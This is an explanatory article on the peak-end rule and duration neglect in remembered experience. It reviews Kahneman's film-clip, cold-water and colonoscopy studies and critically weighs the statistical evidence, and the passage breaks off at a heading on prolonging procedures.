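# The peak-end rule, duration neglect and the manipulation of remembered experience

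## Lived experience, remembered experience and how each is measured

The peak-end rule is a psychological finding about how people judge past experiences. When people look back on a medical procedure or an unpleasant noise and rate how bad it was overall, their rating tends to be close to the average of how bad it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the length of the experience has little effect on the rating. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and several collaborators described both effects in the early 1990s, mostly by studying short, unpleasant episodes in laboratories and hospitals.

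The findings matter in practice because people usually have only their memory to rely on when deciding whether to do something again. Firms, hospitals and AI developers also collect ratings after the fact and act on them. If those ratings leave out most of what people went through, raising them may not improve the experience. To find out how much an experience and the later judgement of it can differ, researchers need to measure the experience as it happens and the judgement afterwards.

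### From the moment to the next choice

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin distinguished several things that economists had come to call "utility". For Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century philosopher, utility meant pleasure and pain. Modern economists use the word for the weight an outcome carries in a person's decisions, which they infer from the person's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin call this second sense decision utility. To show that the two senses can differ, they describe a patient with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives an electric shock. By the next morning the patient has forgotten the shock and has no preference between the toasters. An economist who saw only the patient's choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good.

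Most people remember their past experiences, so several steps link what they felt to what they later choose. The first is the momentary rating, a report a person gives during an experience of how good or bad they feel right now. The feeling behind the report is called "instant utility" in the 1997 paper. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, collected these ratings with a sliding knob that lit up a row of 15 lights, with red for negative feelings, green for positive ones and a single yellow light in the middle for neutral. A computer recorded the knob's position every second.

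Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reject economists' long-standing objection that nobody can measure a private feeling. They point out that psychologists measure loudness and felt warmth, which are just as private. Reported loudness rises with the physical strength of the sound in an orderly way that is similar across people, and the same holds for the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks.

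After the episode ends, the person can give a retrospective rating, a single judgement of the whole ("remembered utility"). In the laboratory this might be a mark on a line that runs from no discomfort to a great deal. People make the same kind of judgement when a friend asks how the dentist was. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, point out that the person has to recall the feelings and then combine them into one judgement, and that both steps are fallible.

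Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that people can learn from their own past only through what they remember of it, so a distorted memory distorts the next decision. In a cold-water experiment, for example, most participants chose to repeat the longer of two painful trials. People's beliefs about how future experiences will feel ("predicted utility") are also unreliable. In two experiments, people who were to have the same ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or hear the same music, repeatedly for a week could not predict how their liking for it would change.

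### Adding up moments

Total experience, the remaining quantity, is not something anyone reports. A researcher calculates it from the momentary ratings:

$$\text{total experience} = r_1 d_1 + r_2 d_2 + \dots + r_n d_n$$

Each $r$ is a momentary rating and each $d$ is how long it lasts. Ten minutes of discomfort at level 6 therefore count the same as twenty minutes at level 3. If the rating changes continuously, the sum becomes the area under a curve. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect machine that would trace a person's pleasure on a moving sheet, so that the area under the line gave the quantity of happiness.

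Fredrickson and Kahneman argue for measuring suffering as a sum, using the example of a patient who gets one painful injection every day. If you agree that the difference in suffering between nine injections and seven is the pain of the eighth and ninth, you have already agreed to add up the pain.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin reach the same rule more formally. They assume that adding a stretch of time in which a person feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged. They assume that raising the level of feeling at any point never lowers the total. And they assume that replacing one stretch with a better one always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it. Apart from some technical conditions, anyone who accepts all this must rank experiences by

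$$\int v(u(t))\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is the level of feeling at time $t$ and $v$ is a function that may stretch or squeeze the rating scale but keeps zero at zero and never reverses the order. With one further assumption, which amounts to saying that equal steps on the scale mean equal differences in feeling, $v$ drops out and the plain sum remains.

Neutral feeling needs to be scored as zero. If it were coded as 1, every extra minute of feeling nothing in particular would add to the total, and a long, dull afternoon could outscore a brief pleasure.

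The assumption about replacing one stretch with another allows for earlier events to affect later ones. A strenuous walk is a worse prospect after a morning of tennis than after a morning at a desk, but Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that the tennis changes how the walk feels, and the ratings during the walk already include that. The assumption does rule out any credit for order itself: discomfort of 2, then 5, then 8 has the same total as 8, then 5, then 2. Anyone who thinks that an improving experience is better than a worsening one made of the same moments will reject the assumption. The analysis covers only situations in which somebody has already judged that felt quality is a relevant standard, and whether a sum of moments is the right measure of welfare is a separate dispute.

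### Temporal monotonicity

Summing the moments of an episode implies a principle called temporal monotonicity, which holds that adding a painful moment makes the episode worse and adding a pleasant one makes it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman write that it has "the force of a logical principle". If the longer of two painful episodes contains everything in the shorter one plus some more pain, nothing in it can make up for the extra pain.

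The principle also requires fewer assumptions than the full theory. Suppose an episode has discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8, and the person recovers at once when it ends. Adding a neutral period does not change how bad the episode is, so 2-5-8 is exactly as bad as 2-5-8-0. Raising the final 0 to 4 makes the person feel worse for a while and better at no point, so 2-5-8-4 cannot be the better episode. This conclusion holds even if the step from 2 to 5 is not as large as the step from 5 to 8.

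### The peak-end score, and 2-5-8 against 2-5-8-4

The peak-end rule replaces the sum with something much simpler:

$$\text{peak-end score} = w \times \text{peak} + (1 - w) \times \text{end}$$

The peak is the most intense momentary rating, the end is the final one, and $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the peak. With $w = ½$, the score is the average of the two. The formula doesn't include duration, so it implies duration neglect.

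Fredrickson and Kahneman define duration neglect as duration having little or no *independent* effect on the retrospective rating. A long ordeal may well hurt more by the end than a short one, because patience and strength run out. Length then affects the rating by making the peak and the ending worse, but it adds little beyond this.

In a 1992 study, Carol Varey and Kahneman tested how people combine moments (described in both Fredrickson and Kahneman, and Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues). Participants read a series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during something unpleasant, such as exposure to loud drilling or standing in an awkward position. The episodes lasted 15 to 35 minutes, and participants were told that recovery was immediate. They then judged how bad each episode had been overall. Two of the series were 2-5-8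 and 2-5-8-4, the same pair as above, and people rated the longer one as *less* bad.

The table gives the score of each series under three rules, with every five-minute interval counting as one unit of time. The series in the last column is invented for comparison. Higher numbers mean more discomfort.

| Rule | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 | 2-5-8-6 (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 19 | 21 |
| Average of all moments | 5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
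| Peak-end score, equal weights | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The sum rises from 15 to 19, so people who added up the moments would have called the longer episode worse. They called it better, so summation does not describe how they judged. The peak-end score falls from 8 to 6, which matches their judgements. Changing the weights hardly matters, because the longer series scores $4 + 4w$, where $w$ is the weight on the peak, and this is below 8 unless the ending has no weight.

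But the ordinary average falls as well, from 5 to 4.75, so a researcher cannot use this pair of series to tell a person who looks only at the peak and the end from a person who averages every moment. That requires a series like the one in the last column. Its final rating of 6 raises the average because it is above the earlier average of 5, but lowers the peak-end score because it is below the earlier ending of 8. The claim that people notice only two moments is easily confused with the claim that they do not add moments up, but it needs considerably more evidence.

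Varey and Kahneman collected judgements of many short series. According to Fredrickson and Kahneman, a later reanalysis found that the peak and the ending, weighted equally, accounted for 94% of the variance in judgements across episodes. Duration accounted for a further 3%, a small but statistically significant effect. The 94% figure is impressive, but it does not rule out the average as an explanation, because in short series like these the peak, the ending and the average will often rise and fall together.

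The participants were also reading numbers about somebody else. They had no feelings of their own to recall, so forgetting cannot explain the result, and the error must have been in how they combined the numbers. People also accept temporal monotonicity when they can see that it applies. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people shown both a long and a short hypothetical episode almost always choose the short one. Most violate the principle only when they judge such episodes one at a time.

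Those one-at-a-time judgements can be defended, because "How bad was it?" can refer to an amount, like the distance of a journey, or to a level, like its speed. If it refers to a level, giving 2-5-8-4 the milder rating is reasonable, just as a slow final hour lowers the average speed of a trip. But that rating is a poor basis for choosing which of the two episodes to repeat, because the person will have to live through the whole amount.

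### Measuring ordinary days

A sliding knob works for a two-minute film but not for a whole day, so psychologists use experience sampling to follow people through their lives. They prompt people at many moments in the day to record where they are, what they are doing and how they feel. *SEMA3*, a paper about a smartphone platform for such surveys, describes an early study in which a psychologist had nine adults report their feelings roughly once an hour for 30 days. Researchers later used beepers, and then phones, to prompt people. The wording of the question matters a great deal, because people answer "How do you feel right now?" from current experience and "How do you feel in general?" from what they believe about themselves.

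Experience sampling records only some moments, and researchers have to assume that these represent the rest. Random timing makes the assumption reasonable. An activity that lasts six hours will coincide with about six times as many prompts as one that lasts one hour, so the simple mean of the answers weights each activity by its length without anyone timing it. The method misses most brief or rare events. It is also expensive and interrupts people all day.

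*A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues, 2004) introduced a cheaper substitute, the day reconstruction method. Participants first divide the previous day into episodes, like scenes in a film, and write down when each began and ended. For each episode, they then report what they were doing, who was with them and how they felt, rating 12 descriptions of feeling (such as "happy" and "hassled") from 0 to 6. In the study, 909 employed women used the method to describe the previous day, on which they had all worked. On average they divided it into 14 episodes of about an hour each.

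Because each episode has a recorded length, the researcher can weight enjoyment by time. Someone who commutes for one hour at an enjoyment of 2 and then has dinner with friends for two hours at 5 has a total of 12 and a time-weighted average of 4. Whole days are about equally long, so the total and the average rank them in nearly the same order. The two rankings can differ for episodes of different lengths, like the pair in the 1992 study.

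Strictly, the day reconstruction method still collects retrospective ratings, though of short episodes recalled the next day, so a bad last five minutes could in principle colour the report of a whole meeting. Its developers call experience sampling the gold standard and check their results against it. The most persuasive match is in tiredness, which fell through the morning and climbed again later, as it does in experience-sampling data. If the women had been answering from common sense, they would presumably have reported getting steadily more tired through the day. Asking about particular episodes also produced less flattering answers than general questions do. People in earlier surveys had put time with their children at the top of the list of enjoyable activities, but in the reconstructed days looking after children ranked only a little above housework, working and commuting.

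Kahneman later named the two sides of these comparisons. The *experiencing self* is the person who lives through each moment and could answer "Does it hurt now?" The *remembering self* is the same person afterwards, who answers "How was it?" and chooses what to do next. Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, observe that people mostly ignore the difference between the two questions in everyday conversation, although only the second requires accurate recall and a sensible way of combining feelings spread over time. The selves are labels for two ways of questioning one person, and their definitions leave open which answer should count for more.

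Retrospective and momentary reports can differ considerably in practice. *Ecological Momentary Assessment as a Measure of Intervention Change*, which draws on four trials of digital mental health programmes, compared the two as measures of rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over the same bad thoughts. Participants' retrospective reports correlated with the average of their momentary reports at only 0.28 to 0.47. For change over the course of a trial, the correlations fell to between 0.03 and 0.20, and none was statistically significant. Some of this disagreement is measurement noise, which is especially large in change scores. Even so, a clinic that asked patients only at the end of treatment whether they ruminated less could reach a different conclusion from one that had asked them throughout.

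## Film clips and cold water: the experiments that established the rule

Low correlations between momentary and retrospective reports show that people's memories of an experience differ from what they felt at the time, but not how they differ. To learn how, researchers have to vary the length of an experience while changing as little else as possible. Fredrickson and Kahneman did this with short films in 1993. A cold-water experiment published later that year tested whether people would act on their retrospective judgements.

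### Films without a plot

Fredrickson and Kahneman picked twelve films with little plot. Six showed pleasant scenes, such as a puppy playing with a flower, waves breaking on a beach and penguins diving off a glacier. The other six were hard to watch and included footage of an amputation and of Holocaust victims. Each film had a long version and a short one, which was roughly the first third of the long one. The subject appeared in the first few moments and stayed on screen, so the long version gave viewers more of the same. On average, the pleasant films ran for about 37 or 110 seconds, and the unpleasant ones for 29 or 84.

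Thirty-two students, half of them women, each saw the short versions of half the films and the long versions of the rest. They moved the sliding knob throughout each film, then marked a 100-millimetre line to show how much pleasure or discomfort they had felt overall.

If viewers were adding up their feelings from moment to moment, tripling the length should have changed their overall ratings a lot. For the pleasant films, the average rating went from 50 to 53, which could easily be chance. For the unpleasant films, it went from 55 to 65, a statistically reliable difference. But viewers' momentary ratings also got worse as the unpleasant films went on, so some effect of length on the overall rating is compatible with duration neglect. When 20 other people watched the long versions, they mostly reported that their feelings had worsened while the content stayed the same.

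To separate the effect of length from the effect of worsening feelings, Fredrickson and Kahneman correlated each viewer's overall ratings with features of that viewer's knob readings, then averaged the correlations across viewers. They defined the peak as the most extreme reading and the end as the mean reading over the last ten seconds.

| Predictor of the overall rating | Pleasant films | Unpleasant films |
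|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| End | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Peak and end, equal weights | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Length | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Length, holding peak and end constant | 0.06 | −0.02 |

The last row is the evidence for duration neglect. Fredrickson and Kahneman warn against relying on it too heavily, because each viewer's correlation is based on only six films and because an extreme reading has more time to occur in a longer film. They trust the overall pattern more. In the unpleasant films, length correlated more strongly with the peak (0.41) than with the overall rating. If viewers had judged the films by adding up moments, length would have correlated more strongly with the overall rating.

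The evidence is weaker for the peak-end rule itself. For the pleasant films, the peak and the end each helped to predict the rating when the other was held constant. For the unpleasant films, the peak alone predicted the rating better than the peak and end together, and the end added almost nothing (a correlation of 0.04 once the peak was held constant). The peak and end readings for those films were so highly correlated (0.91) that their effects were hard to separate.

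Fredrickson and Kahneman also calculated each viewer's average reading over nearly the whole film. They dropped it because it "offered no new information", and kept the peak and the end as simpler measures. That choice is reasonable, but like the short series of numbers in the 1992 study, it leaves open whether people judged the experience by two moments or by all of them.

Viewers rated the long versions of two pleasant films slightly lower than the short ones (30 against 34 for the puppy film, 45 against 51 for the waves), even though their momentary ratings stayed positive all the way through the waves and almost to the end of the puppy film. Adding pleasant moments had apparently made the whole less pleasant, which violates temporal monotonicity. The gaps are small, though, and different people saw the two versions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

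### Memory as a few photographs

Fredrickson and Kahneman explain their results with an image from Milan Kundera's novel *Immortality*, in which memory takes photographs and doesn't make films. Photographs, however vivid, don't show how long an experience lasted.

In the snapshot model, a person who judges a past episode recalls a few moments and takes a weighted average of how good or bad those moments felt. Most of the episode gets a weight of zero. The weights add up to one however long the episode was, so an extra ten minutes can change the judgement only by supplying a new snapshot, such as a milder ending.

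An earlier experiment by Fredrickson suggests that the ending is one of the snapshots because people take it to be the end, rather than because it is the most recent moment. Pairs of strangers talked for several hours. Those who believed that the acquaintance was now over judged the whole relationship largely by how they had felt in the final conversation. Those who expected to continue on another day showed no such link, although their last conversation was just as recent.

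A second film experiment tested the model's claim about memory. Ninety-six students watched the same films without using the knob, then ranked them for a videotape that future participants would supposedly watch. The aim was to minimize the *overall* unpleasantness of the unpleasant tape and to make the pleasant one as pleasant as possible. This wording addresses the worry that people asked "how much discomfort?" might have rated the worst moment, because a long unpleasant film plainly adds more unpleasantness to a tape than a short one.

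Half the students knew before watching that they would rank the films, and half learned this only at the end. The correlation between a film's length and its rank for unpleasantness was 0.24 among those who knew in advance and 0.12 among those who had to rely on memory. The snapshot model predicts this drop, but it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The 0.12 correlation was small but statistically significant, so Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin overstate the result when they write in 1997 that length had no effect on the rankings.

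The order of the pleasant films also changed when students ranked them from memory. The puppy and penguin films rose, while the films of waves and a flight over an African landscape fell. The puppy film had been the least enjoyable of the six to watch. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspect that these students were by then judging the idea of each film instead of recalling how it had felt, and a puppy with a flower is a nicer idea than waves on a beach. If they are right, the students relied only partly, or not at all, on snapshots of their own feelings.

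### Sixty seconds or ninety

Rankings for an imaginary videotape had no consequences for the people who made them. In the cold-water experiment, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues gave people a choice whose outcome they expected to experience.

The participants were 32 male students, each paid $10. The experimenter told them that the study concerned differences between the left and right hands, and that they would put a hand in cold water on three occasions. In the short trial, a participant kept one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then left it in for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15 °C. The experimenter warmed the water by switching between two hidden pumps, and the switch made no audible difference. Half the participants had the long trial first, and the researchers also balanced which hand was used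 in each trial. Between the two trials, participants spent seven minutes filling in a personality questionnaire.

The researchers report using a seven-litre tub of water at 14.1 °C, kept moving by a pump. Water at that temperature doesn't sound very painful, and when Mind Hacks' *Why you might prefer more pain* (2013) described the experiment, several readers wrongly suspected a misplaced decimal point. Participants recorded their discomfort on a meter that ran from 0 to 14, and after a minute they put it at a little over 8. The discomfort was real but moderate, so another half minute of it was not much to risk.

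After the second trial, each participant said which of the two he would repeat if he were paid to come back the next day, and which he wanted for the third trial, which never took place. Of the 32 participants, 22 chose the long trial, which nobody trying to minimise his pain would have done.

The meter readings make it possible to work out what the peak-end rule predicts. At 60 seconds the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long trial, after which it fell by 2.65. Treating the 60-second reading as the peak, and weighting peak and end equally:

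$$\text{short trial: } \frac{8.44 + 8.44}{2} = 8.44$$

$$\text{long trial: } \frac{8.34 + (8.34 - 2.65)}{2} \approx 7.0$$

The long trial gets the lower score and so should leave the better memory, which matches the majority's choice.

Participants differed widely in how much their discomfort eased as the water warmed. For 21 of them, it fell by two points or more in the final half minute. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that this group's discomfort averaged 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90, which gives the long trial a peak-end score of about 6.5. Seventeen of the 21 chose to repeat the long trial. The other 11 participants felt little or no improvement, so their peak-end scores for the two trials were about equal. Five of them chose the long trial and six chose the short one.

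That near-even split may be the most telling result in the experiment. These 11 men had endured 30 more seconds of about the same discomfort without feeling any relief. If duration had mattered much to them, nearly all of them should have picked the short trial. But with only 11 men, a split of 5 to 6 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about a sixth to three-quarters. The researchers also didn't assign participants to feel relief or not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how closely they attended to the water.

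### What participants knew about the length

A simple explanation would be that participants lost track of time. After choosing, they compared the two trials on several scales, including which had lasted longer. Six thought the long trial had been the shorter one, nine reported no difference, and the remaining 17 of 32, a slim majority, got it right. The average answer was in the correct direction.

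Participants' choices also had little to do with which trial they thought was longer. Their choices correlated only 0.16 with their comparisons of the durations, but 0.80 with their comparisons of overall discomfort. Of the 32 participants, 17 knew which trial was longer and 22 chose it, so at least seven must have done both. One participant muttered after comparing the durations, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

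The film viewers also noticed a difference in length. They estimated that the long versions were about twice as long as the short ones, though they were actually three times as long. In both papers the researchers conclude that duration neglect is a matter of attention. People can say how long an experience lasted if asked, but they don't think of its length when they judge how bad it was.

### Was choosing the long trial a mistake?

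Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues say it was. No participant mentioned an advantage of the long trial that might have made the extra pain worthwhile. They also doubt that anyone who chose it would have kept his hand in the slowly warming water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds.

The remark about the towel is persuasive, but it is a prediction, and the experiment never gave participants that option. The nearest evidence comes from the interviews and observations that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin describe. All the participants pulled their hands out quickly as soon as they were allowed, and none described the last part of the long trial as pleasant. Relief was stronger after the short trial, so nobody was putting up with the extra half minute for a nicer aftermath.

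People choosing between hypothetical episodes side by side also favored ending the pain sooner. This helps answer the objection that a man who reaches for the towel at the 60-second mark doesn't know the water is about to warm up, so his action tells us little about his considered preference. The cold-water participants never saw such a comparison. They had only two memories, and nobody had told them that the first 60 seconds were the same in both.

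Given those memories, the choice was quite sensible. On average, participants thought that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been easier to cope with. They also leaned towards thinking that it had been less cold at its worst moment, which was false. A person who believes all this *should* pick the long trial, even knowing that it takes longer. The error came earlier, when he turned the experience into a judgement, and the decision then carried it forward. (One complication is that participants made these comparisons after choosing, so some of the answers may be justifications.)

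Calling it an error assumes that less total pain is better. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, defends that assumption by arguing that pain is bad whenever it occurs in an episode. Beardman (2000) responds to him in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*.

### Two moments, or the average of all of them?

A simple average of every moment fits the film results about as well as the peak-end rule does. The cold-water experiment is more likely to distinguish between the two.

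If discomfort fell steadily from 8.34 to 5.69 during the last 30 seconds of the long trial, it averaged about 7.0 over that half minute. The long trial would then have had the lower average only if discomfort in the first minute averaged more than 7.0. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues published the second-by-second curves as a graph, and Mind Hacks describes discomfort as starting at the low end of the scale and rising steadily. A steady rise from, say, 2 to 8.34 averages only about 5.2. The extra half minute would then raise the average for the whole trial to about 5.8, and people who averaged every moment would have preferred the short trial.

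If discomfort rose steadily, it would have had to start at about 5.7, above the low end of the 14-point scale, for the two rules to agree. For the 21 men who felt clear relief, it would have had to start at only about 4.4. A steep early rise followed by a plateau, or a sudden drop once the water began to warm, would lower the required starting point further. The curves are therefore evidence against a plain average, though not decisive evidence.

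The cold-water experiment can't show whether the peak matters, because both trials were designed to have practically the same worst moment. A rule that used only the ending would predict the same choices. So would a rule that favoured any experience that improved over time, and Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues accept that the speed of improvement probably matters too. For unpleasant experiences, then, the evidence for the ending comes from the cold-water experiment, and the evidence for the peak comes from the film clips, where the ending added nothing.

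### Repeating the result

Thirty-two men from one university, with a median age of about 22, are a narrow basis for a general rule about memory. The main result was also close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. A fair coin tossed 32 times would produce a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 about one time in 20.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 new participants and no discomfort meter, in case the constant reporting had made the worst and last moments stand out. This time 24 chose the long trial, which alone is weaker evidence than the first result. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 participants, or two-thirds, chose the long trial. If they had chosen at random, a count at least that high would occur less than one time in a hundred.

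Charles Schreiber and Kahneman then found the same preference with noise, in a 1996 study that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin summarise. Participants heard an unpleasant sound for ten seconds at 78 decibels, and also the same sound followed by four more seconds at a quieter 66. When asked which they would hear again, they tended to choose the longer one. The preference persisted over ten decisions, five of which were between a long sound and a short one, so a little practice did not eliminate it.

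Kahneman was involved in all of these experiments. An independent repeat of the cold-water choice is hard to find, even though *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) still counts the experiment among three that first demonstrated the rule. In a blog post, the neuroscientist Reza Shadmehr (2013) describes a related experiment with a similar result, in which people preferred a longer muscular effort that tapered off gradually to a shorter one that ended abruptly. The film method has been used more widely, and *From Experience to Memory* (2019) reports that several later studies also compared continuous ratings with an overall one.

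All of these episodes were over within a couple of minutes, and the people in the film, water and noise experiments only had to sit through them. Fredrickson and Kahneman were unsure how widely the findings would apply. They asked whether, if prisoners gradually get used to prison, a longer sentence would leave them with a milder memory of it and make them less afraid of going back.

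## The colonoscopy studies: changing an ending to change a memory

Hospital procedures are a harder test of the peak-end rule than films or cold water because they can last an hour, the pain can be severe, and the patient may later have to decide whether to repeat the procedure. In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), the physician Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman followed 154 people having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up hard masses such as kidney stones.

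### Pain recorded minute by minute

Every 60 seconds, patients rated their pain by pointing to a scale. An hour after the procedure, they used the same scale to rate their total pain. The colonoscopies lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, according to an early account by Kahneman and colleagues, so patients who added up their pain would have reached very different totals.

The length of a colonoscopy had almost no correlation with the pain patients remembered (0.03). Pain at the worst moment was the best predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6, followed by pain at the end, at about 0.4. Combined, the two had a correlation of 0.67 with remembered pain. Shadmehr reports that the pattern held for both colonoscopy and lithotripsy, although colonoscopy hurt more at the start than at the end, while lithotripsy began mildly and got worse.

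Kahneman later illustrated the result with two of the patients, whose records the study guide LitCharts describes. Patient A's colonoscopy took 8 minutes and ended when the pain was at its peak, 8 out of 10. Patient B's took 24 minutes and reached the same peak, but the pain eased over the second half. A remembered the procedure as worse than B did, although most people who look at the two records think B had the worse time.

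Some patients give high numbers to everything, which partly explains why their worst-moment ratings agree with their remembered ratings. The length of a procedure is measured by a clock, so this habit doesn't affect it. That difference alone could make peaks and endings look more important than length. Redelmeier and Kahneman could partly check for this with 53 patients who rated nothing until afterwards, while an observer estimated their pain every minute. The average of the observer's peak and end estimates still predicted what the patients later reported, with a correlation of 0.71, which the patients' rating habits can't explain.

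The doctors neglected duration too. When Redelmeier and Kahneman asked them whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic, their answers were almost unrelated to how long the procedure had taken (a correlation of 0.05).

Some patients gave a second rating six months after colonoscopy or a year after lithotripsy. These ratings correlated with the first ones at 0.77 for colonoscopy and 0.54 for lithotripsy, and the peak and the end predicted them nearly as well. So the ending seems to affect ratings well beyond the first hour, when it is still fresh in the mind, though some patients may have been remembering their earlier answer rather than the pain.

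However, this study didn't change how any procedure ended, so patients whose procedures ended mildly may have differed from the others in many other ways. To find out whether a milder ending *causes* a milder memory, researchers had to change the ending for some patients and not for others.

### The randomized trial

In *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested whether changing the end of a colonoscopy would change how patients remembered it. Between November 1994 and December 1995 they approached 733 outpatients at a Toronto hospital, and 682 agreed to take part. For 337 of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes, without suction, inflation or extra anaesthetic, before removing it. This was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients less painful than what had come before. The other 345 had the standard procedure.

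A computer-generated random schedule assigned each patient an ending. Staff opened the sealed envelope containing the instruction only once the instrument had reached the far end of the large bowel or could go no further, so until then the doctor could not treat the two groups differently. After that the doctor knew the assignment, so the trial can't rule out slightly gentler handling on the way out. Staff stayed in position and behaved as usual during the added minutes, and nobody told patients whether their procedure had been extended.

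Patients rated their pain every minute by moving a marker on a picture of a thermometer. Once the drugs had worn off, they marked their total discomfort on a 10-centimetre line. They also ranked the colonoscopy in a list of eight unpleasant events, such as an ordinary visit to the dentist or two days in bed with flu. The researchers then searched Ontario's medical billing records for later colonoscopies at any facility in the province, over a median of 5.3 years.

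| | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Pain in the first 3 minutes (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Pain in the middle 3 minutes | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Pain in the final 3 minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Rank among eight events (8 = worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

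The final minutes hurt less with the extended ending (P < 0.001), and patients remembered less discomfort (P = 0.006) and ranked the procedure as less unpleasant (P = 0.002). The difference in remembered discomfort was small, at half a point or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect looks larger among the patients with the worst memories of the procedure. With the standard ending, 14.0% of patients ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight events, compared with 8.3% with the extended ending.

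### How much pain the longer ending added

Unlike the cold-water experiment, the trial doesn't show that the group who remembered less pain had suffered more. The two groups' procedures differed in length by less than a minute on average, which is well within what chance would produce given how much individual procedures varied. Average pain was, if anything, slightly lower with the extended ending.

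Multiplying average pain by average length gives a rough figure for total experience:

$$\text{standard: } 3.7 \times 26.8 \approx 99$$

$$\text{extended: } 3.5 \times 27.6 \approx 97$$

The totals are practically the same. Leaving the instrument in place must have added some discomfort, but one more minute at a level of 1.7 adds only 1.7 to a total of nearly 100. The trial is therefore good evidence that a milder ending leaves a milder memory, but much weaker evidence that patients will overlook substantial extra pain.

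The correlations also support the peak-end rule less than most retellings suggest. Across all patients, remembered discomfort correlated 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with the final pain and 0.56 with the average pain. The correlations with the rankings were in the same order, at 0.26, 0.22 and 0.33. So Shadmehr's general statement that people do not judge a painful experience by its average pain does not fit this trial, where average pain was the best single predictor.

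The comparison is a little unfair to the peak and the end, because each is only part of the record and the average draws on all of it. Redelmeier and colleagues don't report how well the two did together, but their figures set an approximate ceiling. If worst pain and final pain had been unrelated to each other, the best combination of them would have had a correlation of

$$\sqrt{0.44^2 + 0.33^2} = 0.55$$

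and any likely overlap between them would lower this. The plain average predicted memory at least as well as the best mixture of peak and end was likely to. Length, as before, predicted very little (0.10).

Lower average pain probably explains only part of the new ending's effect on memory. Given the correlation of 0.56 and the spread of the two measures, a patient with one more point of average pain remembered about three-quarters of a point more discomfort. The 0.2-point gap in average pain between the groups would then explain about 0.15 of the half-point gap in memory. The rest suggests that the ending had an influence of its own. But the half-point gap is uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9, so the difference in average pain could still account for all of it.

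### Who came back

The researchers made the trial large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share of patients who returned for another colonoscopy. The observed difference was about half that size and not statistically significant, with 53% of patients returning after the extended ending and 48% after the standard one. The odds of returning (the number who returned divided by the number who did not) were 18% higher with the extended ending, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% lower to 59% higher.

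After adjustment for three other factors, the odds of returning were 41% higher (odds ratio 1.41, P = 0.038), with a confidence interval from 2% to 96%. This is the only comparison of the groups' return rates in the abstract of *Memories of colonoscopy*. Later writers have repeated it without the unadjusted result, and *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes return rates only as significantly higher.

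It was reasonable to adjust the comparison. People were more likely to return if they had had a colonoscopy before, if the current one was a follow-up, or if the doctor found something abnormal, and by chance all three were more common in the standard group. But the researchers chose these factors by testing which ones predicted return in the same data, and their principal analysis was the unadjusted comparison. Because the result reached P = 0.038 only after this adjustment, it is suggestive at best.

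The apparent benefit also varied when Redelmeier and colleagues divided patients by how many of the three factors they had. Among those with none or one, 43% returned after the extended ending and 32% after the standard one, or about one extra return for every nine patients given the extended ending. Among those with two or three, the figures were 72% and 71%. The split is plausible, because people who already have a medical reason to come back may well do so whatever they remember, but it depends on factors chosen from the same data.

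Among patients who had come for screening, 49% returned in each group. These roughly 120 patients were too few to rule out a useful effect, but the hope of improving screening attendance mostly concerns people like them.

Patients' memories of the procedure did seem to matter for whether they returned. Their later judgements significantly predicted return, but none of the ratings they gave during the procedure did. Of those who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of the eight events, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad. The extended ending improved these memories only slightly, which may help explain why attendance changed so little.

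The researchers measured memory only on the day of the procedure, but many patients decided whether to return years later. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which the influence of peaks and endings weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks afterwards. By the time a reminder arrived in the post, patients may have been relying on what they knew about colonoscopies in general.

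### Adding discomfort without telling the patient

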